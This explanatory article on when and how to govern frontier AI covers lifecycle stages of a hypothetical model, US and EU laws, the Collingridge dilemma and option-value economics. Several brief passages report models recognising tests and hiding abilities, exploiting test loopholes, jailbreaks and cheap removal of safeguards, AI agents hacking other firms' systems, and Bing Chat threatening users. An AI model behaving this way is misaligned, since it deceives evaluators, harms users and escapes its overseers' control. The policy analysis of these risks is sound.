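# Early Control of AI: Whether and How Governance Should Shape Development and Release

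## What is early control of AI, and where in a product's life can it act?

Early control of a technology is influence over its development or release before its effects are well known or its use is widespread. For artificial intelligence, the body seeking control is usually a public authority, which may be a legislature, a regulator, or an office that can only test and advise. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce images or operate a computer, whereas older systems did one job. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

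Governance covers more than regulation. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, includes voluntary standards, industry norms and the habits of individual companies, along with formal law. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, applies the term to the research, development, deployment and use of AI systems, so it covers a model long before customers use it.

CeSIA's textbook chapter *Governance Foundations* sets out three assumptions that governments have usually made in controlling other technologies over the past decades: that officials can predict how people will use a technology, steer its development, and regulate particular uses. A medicine fits these assumptions fairly well, since its maker runs trials for a stated illness. A general-purpose model fits them less well because it has no single stated use, its developers discover some of its abilities only after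 training, and other groups can copy or reproduce it within months. These difficulties explain the interest in the earlier stages of a model's life.

### One model, from research to other firms' products

Suppose a company in California, with customers in New York and the European Union, decides to build a frontier model called Heron. The stages below are listed in order, but in practice they overlap, and developers go back and forth between them.

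Heron begins as experiments and a dataset. Staff collect, filter and standardise the training examples, and can remove material that contains dangerous knowledge. Outsiders see almost nothing at this stage, but New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the state before it develops a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). An authority could also restrict access to chips or data, since training depends on both. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* goes further and asks governments to define which systems are too risky to build, and to demand safety guarantees before work starts. Decisions are easy to reverse at this stage because no model exists yet.

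Training comes next. The first and largest part, pre-training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the result by alternating between adjustments and tests. The finished model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights has the model. A law can also put a date on a large training run. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once the computing power used in training passes a legal threshold, or once it becomes known that it will. The developer may reply that Heron is less capable than the threshold implies, and the Commission then decides. Officials can also ask for documents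 on the model's architecture, data and energy use.

The company can still stop the training run or delete the weights, though it loses the money already spent. Theft can take away this control, because a dangerous model can leak even if nobody means to release it. The Centre for Future Generations cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as an example. EU law therefore requires cybersecurity for the most capable models and for the buildings and machines that hold them.

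The company's own staff use Heron before anyone outside sees it. This internal use can involve versions with fewer safeguards, including some that comply with any request. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems with permission to read a company's code, change experimental code and start new training runs. Without user reports, press coverage or analysis by rivals, an authority knows little beyond what the company chooses or has to tell it. California's law on frontier models (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Companies must report a serious incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if death or serious injury is imminent. Some of the duties apply only when a company uses a model "extensively" inside, a word that neither law defines.

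The definition of "deploy" can determine whether a rule on deployment covers a developer's internal use of a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors (2025)*, a primer on internal use, found that in most cases the word could cover more than public or commercial release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of 2025, defined it narrowly as access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not have applied to models kept in-house.

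The company can switch Heron off, but undoing what it has already done is harder, because that work may include parts of the next model or may have reached other people's computers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

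Safety testing runs alongside all this and intensifies before release. Testers try to find out whether Heron could help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and whether its safeguards hold. An authority can ask for the results, prescribe the tests, send its own testers or insist on an outside auditor. Refusing release at this stage takes nothing away from customers, so it is a natural point to require approval. It is less clear how many dangers such a requirement would catch. The Centre for Future Generations notes that users bypassed ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, that a little extra training, costing as little as 200 dollars, can remove a model's safeguards, and that a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

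Then a few trusted partners get Heron. Under a US executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before the partners get it. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public may wait longer than that, because partners usually get access before general release. This step is still largely reversible, since the company knows who its partners are and can cut them off.

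An authority can see most at general release, when users complain, researchers test the product and journalists write about it. California and New York require a transparency report before a developer releases a new frontier model, and the EU requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. If customers reach Heron only through the company's servers, the company can add filters, retrain the model or withdraw it. Attackers can still get past filters. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. The company also can't take back the answers Heron has already given, and a competitor can train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation.

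Publishing the weights is different because anyone can then download Heron, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* treats this loss of containment as the central problem of open weights, while crediting such models with wider access and faster research. IISD, a policy institute, highlights the 2026 safety report's finding that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace. An authority that wants a say over the weights themselves needs it before publication, because afterwards it can only pursue particular users or hosts. This applies to capable models too, since the *International AI Safety Report* found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025.

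Many people will use Heron through another firm's product, such as a customer service bot. EU law requires the original developer to give those firms documents on the model's abilities and limits. A firm that modifies Heron takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so most adaptations fall below the threshold. Authorities can see these products and can order one off the market. Changing the model underlying all of them is slower and more expensive, and it is impossible where they run on downloaded copies. By this stage there is plenty of evidence about what Heron does but little freedom to change it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

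### From guidance to approval

The tools that an authority can use at these stages differ in legal force. Guidance, which lawyers often call soft law, has the least. It consists of standards, commitments or agreements that no one can be legally penalised for ignoring. One example is the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, in which they agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. In December the six companies accepted deadlines, including 31 December for hiring an auditor. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

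A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty, a court order or the power to stop a product. The mildest binding rules in this field are disclosure laws, which require developers to publish or report what they do but let them decide whether to release a product. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the summary CalMatters carries, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois's law of July 2026 goes further and is the first in the United States to require independent audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, though developers still don't need anyone's permission to release them.

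The next level up is a power to block, under which a company may release a model unless the authority objects. The top level is approval before release, also called licensing or preclearance, under which the company may not release the model until the authority, or a body acting for it, has cleared it. If officials are slow, the company can go ahead under a blocking power but must wait under an approval requirement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would all let the government block dangerous models. Only one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval for every advanced model. The FRONTIER Act includes the blocking power without any binding federal safety standards, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

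Whether a measure is legally binding does not reliably show how much pressure it puts on developers. The June executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but Fenwick observes that the federal government is also a significant customer, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A binding rule can also be weaker than it looks. California and New York require quarterly summaries without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking the summaries.

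### Whether, when and how strongly

Debates about AI regulation tend to conflate whether to act, when to act, and how strongly. Schiff records urgent calls to "regulate now" and the reply that the proposed rules are premature or poorly thought out. These are separate objections, since better drafting will not fix a premature rule and waiting will not necessarily improve a badly designed one.

People combine timing and strength in different ways. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This amounts to acting now, but lightly. The Centre for Future Generations wants strong measures before development begins. A heavy fine after an accident would also be a strong measure, but a late one.

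"When" to control AI can mean the stage in a model's life or the date on the calendar. Congress could pass a law tomorrow that applies only after an accident, or wait five years and then regulate training. The SAFE AI Act would require testing early in a model's life, before internal use, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Only the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

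### A short chronology

- About 2016: AI policy emerges as a field, by Schiff's dating.
- July 2017: Elon Musk urges US state governors to regulate AI before harm occurs.
- May 2023: Sam Altman of OpenAI asks the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a broader bill than the one Fisher Phillips saw pass a year later.
- 2 August 2025: EU duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
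- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) dates as effective from 1 January 2026.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs the order on voluntary access before release.
- 6 July 2026: Illinois enacts compulsory audits, effective 1 January 2027.
- 2 August 2026: the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models begins.
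- September 2026: Senate negotiators seek a power to block unsafe models, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- 29 September 2026: AI companies sign the voluntary White House accord.
- 3 December 2026: the White House publishes the accord's first deadlines, while the three proposals in Congress remain short of law.

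## Why is the right moment to regulate hard to find?

A model like Heron is easiest to change when people know least about it. David Collingridge set out this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument is that while a technology is young, society has the power to redirect it but doesn't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Later the harm is plain, but "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this line from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

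More research only partly makes up for how little is known about a technology early on. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology keeps changing, and that its effects become evident only as firms build it into products, scale it up and embed it in economic and social life. Chesterman recalls in *When to Regulate AI* that a British Royal Commission studying the motor car in 1906 worried mainly about dust. Carbon dioxide from transport became a serious problem because there were so many cars, an effect nobody could have observed in 1906.

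Technologies become harder to control over time for several reasons. Collingridge described entrenchment, in which other technologies and businesses come to depend on a technology, so changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling point to other causes in his work that later writers tend to neglect. Competition between firms or countries narrows the options, because each rival tries to advance the same approach and nobody explores another. The experts who advise on a technology often work for large organisations or governments committed to it, which makes them too optimistic and shields the technology from criticism.

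Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He preferred corrigible decisions, meaning those where people can discover a mistake soon and correct it cheaply. He called the cost of correction the control cost. Where nobody can estimate that cost, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that abandoning one wastes little money. He also wanted society to maintain several competing technologies, and to favour many small units over a few large ones even though this gives up economies of scale. His case studies covered high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs.

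Frontier AI shows several of these signs, notably heavy spending and dependence on specialised chips, but decisions about it vary widely in how easily they can be reversed. Collingridge's test would distinguish between releasing a model through a company's own servers and publishing the same model's weights, because the company can reverse only the first. Chesterman agrees that making decisions reversible is the more promising route but warns that it is also difficult, since it can amount to acting too late.

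### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is a separate difficulty. Technology tends to change faster than law and institutions can follow. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) treats this as compounding the Collingridge dilemma. The two are easy to confuse because both can make a rule come too late.

The pacing problem and the early ignorance Collingridge described are separate, so solving one doesn't solve the other. A parliament that could pass any law in an afternoon still wouldn't know what to forbid while Heron was a research plan. If a parliament knew every harm in advance but needed three years to pass each law, its rules would come too late, because developers would have moved on to different models.

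The remedies also differ. A slow parliament can let an agency update technical rules without a new statute. That doesn't help officials who don't know what the rules should require, and acting quickly can do harm. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed requirements for an emerging technology risk fixing early assumptions in law.

### What critics of the dilemma dispute

The timeline is one point of dispute. AI only loosely follows the sequence Collingridge assumed, in which a technology develops, spreads and then reveals its effects. Developers replace their models often, so officials can have evidence about one model while the next is still in training. This eases the dilemma for problems that carry over from model to model, such as safeguards that users can bypass, but helps much less with an ability that first appears in the new model.

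Other critics, whom Genus and Stirling review, object that Collingridge treated technology as something that society tries to steer from outside. Asle Kiran, for example, rejects the choice between intervening early in the design and intervening late. On this view, engineers, social scientists and other participants can work out what a technology is for while they are still developing it, and their knowledge and influence grow together. Collingridge answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. His case studies do include that side, but his famous formulation makes "early" and "late" sound like the only two times to intervene.

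A more damaging criticism, from Genus and Stirling, is that Collingridge wanted decisions to emerge from bargaining between groups that share power, each with a veto, but never explained how to decide who counts as affected or how weaker groups could exert influence. This matters for AI because the first half of the dilemma assumes that "society" has control early on. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that a few private companies make many of the important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A public authority may therefore lack both knowledge and power at the start, unless a law has already given it some of each.

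Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue that the dilemma comes from human decisions and institutions, so better institutions can ease it. They cite as an example the EU's AI Act, which provides for regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, developers train and test a system under official supervision before selling it, and the authorities can suspend the trial if serious risks appear. Collingridge never thought the dilemma insoluble, so this proposal applies his advice more than it refutes him. Sandboxes work best for harms that show up in a small supervised trial, and much of the economic debate is about how many harms do.

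### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Several years before Collingridge's book, economists had begun to put a value on keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, criticised studies of environmental damage for treating uncertain effects as if they were certain. Their best-known result concerns land that an owner can either preserve or develop. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. Development is irreversible, so land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. If the owner preserves the land in the first period, both choices remain open in the second, and by then the owner has learned what each is worth.

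Let P be the later benefit of preserving the land and D the later benefit of developing it, and let E stand for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Then:

Option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term is the owner's expected payoff from waiting to see the outcome and then picking the better use. The second is the expected payoff from picking today, based only on averages. Choosing once the outcome is known is never worse on average than choosing before, so the option value is zero or more.

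The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of an owner who does not yet know whether a forest will prove valuable or ordinary. Preserving the forest throughout yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary, while clearing it later yields 140 in either case. At even odds, a promise today to preserve the forest for good is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can then keep a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one. The option value is the difference, 40.

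The result depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn before taking it. It holds even if the decision-maker isn't cautious, since the owner in Fisher's version cares only about average benefits. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion, called the irreversibility effect, in another 1974 article. Later economists found that the effect holds less generally when the decision is how much to develop rather than whether to develop. The OECD adds that there is nothing to gain from waiting if it can't resolve the ignorance.

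Applying this to regulation is harder, because both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that a policy's unrecoverable costs, such as equipment that firms buy to comply, favour waiting, while lasting damage favours acting now.

In Pindyck's example, a pollution policy costs $2 billion and ordinary cost-benefit analysis puts its benefits at $2.5 billion, so the government should adopt it at once. But suppose the government can wait ten years and then learn whether each ton of pollution does more or less damage than it thought. Giving up that chance costs $1.33 billion, and the benefit of acting immediately is $1.24 billion, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollution disappears from the environment half as fast, the benefit of acting immediately rises to $1.49 billion, and the government should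 adopt the same policy now.

An AI rule can involve both kinds of irreversibility. Published weights are like pollution that never clears, while a licensing regime is like a sunk cost because companies reorganise around it and officials and incumbents may come to defend it. Charles Sims, who also works on environmental policy, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best timing more than irreversible damage does. Whether that holds for AI depends on how bad and how lasting the damage could be, which is disputed.

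### Does society learn by waiting or by using?

Two economic models based on this reasoning lead to different recommendations for AI. Both concern how quickly the economy should adopt a technology, and adoption comes after training and release.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The more capable the technology is, the more damage its misuse does.

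Society begins with a belief μ, the probability that a disaster is coming at some point. If one is coming, it arrives at an average rate λ. Each quiet year is mildly good news, and the belief falls according to a simple rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should adopt a new technology once the extra output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and typically speed up later as confidence grows.

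Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial disaster probability of 20% and an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming. The estimated probability then falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and about 8% after twenty. They also suppose that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damages would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

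A better technology should spread more slowly when the damage it could do is large. The potential damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and with fast growth, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it. But if the damage would be smaller than the output from the new technology, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

Private firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could correct that, but either would require the authority to know roughly where the dangers lie. Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to assume some such knowledge, though they stress how uncertain the numbers are.

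Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that regulators may learn about harms only by letting people use the technology. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so regulators learn nothing about harm by waiting if nobody adopts it.

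An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that in each period AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. Ignore discounting. Someone who expects to learn nothing should adopt AI only if the probability of harm, here written μ, is below 25%. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and that society can then withdraw it if it is. The expected gain is 1 − 4μ in the first period and 1 − μ in the second, since society keeps AI only if it proved safe. The total is positive as long as μ is below 40%. Between 25% and 40%, adoption is worth the expected loss in the first period because it lets society learn whether to keep AI.

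**The two models differ on whether learning depends on use.** Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and instead assumes that the rate depends on adoption. He then works out how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with when nobody expects to learn. Here, an optimist expects AI's benefits to exceed its damage, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

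| How society learns about harm | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| Through time or laboratory tests | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

Whether adoption can be reversed matters almost as much as how society learns about harms. Even if harms appear only in use, an optimist should be somewhat slower to adopt a system when adoption can't be undone. The case for speed is strongest when harms appear only in use and society can withdraw the system afterwards.

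Neither assumption fits every harm from AI. Gans argues that laboratory learning works well when the thing being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials do. It works badly when people change their behaviour in response. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. Testers can more plausibly check before release whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, and use would be a terrible way to find out. Even for that risk, tests are an imperfect guide to what a system does in practice.

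The practical advice differs less than the models do. Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their conclusion that early adoption may help society learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. He also wants public money for alternative kinds of AI, in case the dominant kind proves harmful and society needs to switch. Collingridge similarly advised keeping options open.

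### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the method carries over to real decisions. An authority faces a new kind of AI model and has three choices:

- **Impose a full rule now.** This costs 10 in compliance and lost benefits, and it prevents the harm.
- **Wait.** This costs nothing if the model proves harmless, and 40 if control proves necessary, because the harm has begun and late control is expensive.
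- **Build capacity.** The authority spends 1 on staff, test facilities and legal powers that it holds in reserve. If control proves necessary, it can then act sooner, and the cost is 15 instead of 40.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue for keeping choices open on a far larger scale than this third option.

Let p be the probability that control proves necessary. On average, the full rule costs 10, waiting costs 40p and building capacity costs 1 + 15p. Waiting is cheapest when p is below 4%, because 40p is then less than 1 + 15p. The full rule is cheapest when p is above 60%, because 1 + 15p is then more than 10. Between those values, building capacity is cheapest.

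If the authority could only wait or impose the full rule, it would switch between them at p = 25%. Two officials who put p at 15% and 40% would then disagree about which to choose, but both should choose the middle option when it is available.

The first change is to make the early rule hard to repeal, so that an unnecessary rule stays in force and costs another 10. The average cost of the rule becomes 10 + 10(1 − p), and the rule is better than capacity only when p is above 76%. Gans's argument suggests one way this could happen. A rule that stops people from using a technology may also prevent them from producing the evidence that would justify repealing the rule.

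The second change assumes that the rule fails to prevent the harm in one out of every ten cases where control is necessary, perhaps because developers move abroad or the rule covers the wrong models. In those cases, society bears both the cost of the rule and the late cost of 40. The average cost is then 10 + 4p, which is lower than the average cost of capacity only when p is above about 82%. The table gives the average cost of each choice, with the two changes applied separately.

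| Probability that control proves necessary | Wait | Build capacity | Full rule | Full rule, hard to repeal | Full rule, fails one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 10 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 10.8 |
| 50% | 20 | 8.5 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| 70% | 28 | 11.5 | 10 | 13 | 12.8 |
| 90% | 36 | 14.5 | 10 | 11 | 13.6 |

If the rule fails more than 15% of the time, building capacity has a lower expected loss at every value of p, even when control is certain to prove necessary. This slightly understates the case for the rule, because a regulator that enforces one would normally have staff and test facilities too. If those reduce the loss caused by failure from 40 to 15, the threshold rises to 40%.

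The case for the middle option depends just as heavily on its own assumptions. If capacity cuts the late cost only from 40 to 30, the middle option is cheapest between 10% and 30%. If capacity cuts the cost only to 36 or higher, the middle option is never cheapest, and the authority must choose between waiting and a full rule. An office with skilled staff but no power to act on what they find could easily reduce the cost that little.

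The best choice also depends on the size of the harm. Suppose that late control costs 400 instead of 40, and that building capacity reduces this to 150. The full rule then has the lowest expected cost at any probability above 6%. Two people who agree that harm is unlikely can therefore favour different policies. Someone who fears a catastrophe may want a strict rule, while someone who expects repairable harm may prefer to wait or build capacity.

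## What is the case for setting up oversight now?

People who want governments to act now on AI disagree about what to do. Some would give officials staff, information and legal powers immediately but hold off on most rules about what developers may build or release. Others want enforceable limits now, because some harms cannot be undone and there may be no proof of the danger until the harm occurs.

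### Capacity before rules

Winter and Bullock, two legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, make a detailed case for the first position in *Radical Optionality*, their essay of April 2026. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. They define this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
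2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society can't wait until the systems exist.

They do not defend the first assumption. In a shorter version of the argument published in July, Bullock (2026) does not try to persuade readers who are certain that such systems will not arrive in their lifetimes.

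The strategy is "radical" because of how much its supporters would spend on it. Winter and Bullock want governments to put almost unlimited money and effort into capacity. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they reason, a 5% chance of improving so large a transition is worth the price. The cost they do worry about is slower innovation, so they chose measures that they expect to burden developers lightly:

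- Require developers to publish basic safety policies and to report more sensitive details to a federal office. Later, add independent audits of whether the policies are adequate and whether companies follow them.
- Protect employees who tell the government about serious dangers, even if their employer has broken no law.
- Share test results between agencies and with allied governments, and clarify antitrust law so that companies can exchange safety information.
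- Let agencies update legal definitions, and write some rules so that they take effect only when a stated trigger occurs.
- Give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, a basis in statute, more money and a wider mandate.
- Write voluntary security standards to protect model weights, and make compliance a condition of federal contracts.
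- Reform government pay and hiring, and keep a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies.
- Leave state AI laws in place until Congress has decided what should replace them.

Definitions written into law can quickly become outdated. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its advanced reasoning system. Legislators would have needed a new bill to lower the threshold, while an agency could have changed it much faster.

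Winter and Bullock's claim that the burden is light is most convincing for reporting. They estimate that a federal rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock concede that audits cost more.

### Why start before the danger is clear?

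A regulator needs rare specialists, secure ways to handle companies' secrets, and powers that only a legislature can grant. Private companies sometimes pay those specialists many times a government salary. The UK's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its US counterpart, and Bullock credits it with early successes, which suggests that money can speed up the setup. But the institute works without a regulatory statute, and a body that can penalise companies needs more groundwork. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss the opposite mistake to waiting too long. They think Europe risks passing rules before it has the expertise to enforce them.

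Developers also know far more about their models than officials do, and they largely choose what to share. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. An engineer's email about a possible defect can become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers often advise companies against writing such things down, even internally. A legal duty to document risks takes away the option of keeping no record, and it lets courts compare one developer's precautions with another's.

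Outside experts can run into the same difficulty even when a company lets them in. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the headline finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the public cannot see most of the support for it. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence because the details could help other developers move faster. If so, confidential reports to a government office would be a better remedy than compulsory publication.

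A third argument is that industries become harder to change over time, as Collingridge observed. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A company can build record-keeping into its methods fairly cheaply while it is still developing them. Later, the change costs more and the company has more money to spend on resisting it. But Winter and Bullock point out that regulations are also hard to change once in place. The argument therefore supports early record-keeping better than early prohibitions, which do more harm if they turn out to be mistaken.

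Finally, an unprepared government may overreact. Winter and Bullock expect that if the public suddenly realised how much AI will change society, it would demand harsh rules, and officials without expertise would write them badly. They cite a scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in which the United States abruptly takes AI development away from private companies and starts a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Bullock adds that developers might prefer a government that can respond in a more targeted way. The evidence for this political prediction is weaker than the evidence that companies withhold information.

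### How much proof should come first?

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts help prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting on little evidence and waiting for more. Its January 2025 edition says that early measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared. If AI abilities advance suddenly, waiting could even make it impossible to reduce the risk. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The series makes no policy recommendations.

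Waiting does not guarantee better evidence. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. In 2025, some companies had to decide whether to release new models when tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

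Developers face the same dilemma in their safety work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about highly capable future systems, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe, but accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. It proposes preparing for some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the abilities that would cause them. This works only if safety research advances quickly enough for developers to anticipate the deferred risks.

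Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive legal rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence.

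They propose 15 goals of this kind, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and documented shutdown procedures. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had met nine fully and five partly. The United Kingdom, Canada and the US federal government had each met only one, by creating an AI institute.

The articles the essay criticises include one by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors calling for evidence-based AI policy, but the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani's group asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, but also favoured a registry and incident reporting, without specifying what role regulators should have in these. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose, and compare calls for more proof with the delaying tactics of tobacco companies.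 The affiliations are a reason to examine the article's argument closely, but they don't make it wrong.

Some opponents fear that documentation requirements will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is too optimistic, because an agency can gain staff and political allies who want it to have a larger role regardless of what the information shows. But this risk is still a weak reason to keep the information from a legislature.

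### How far can AI move while a law takes effect?

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026).

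Suppose that a law takes 18 months to apply, as one proposal in Congress largely would. If the recent trend held, the delay would span five doublings:

18 ÷ 3.6 = 5, and 2⁵ = 32

A horizon of 27 hours would grow to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. At the older seven-month pace, it would grow about sixfold instead.

The estimated pace of growth is more robust than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Applied to the 3.6-month estimate, a 10% error would put growth over 18 months between about 23 and 47 times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the date at which models reach a given level by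 only about four months. Long tasks are also hard to calibrate. In January, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

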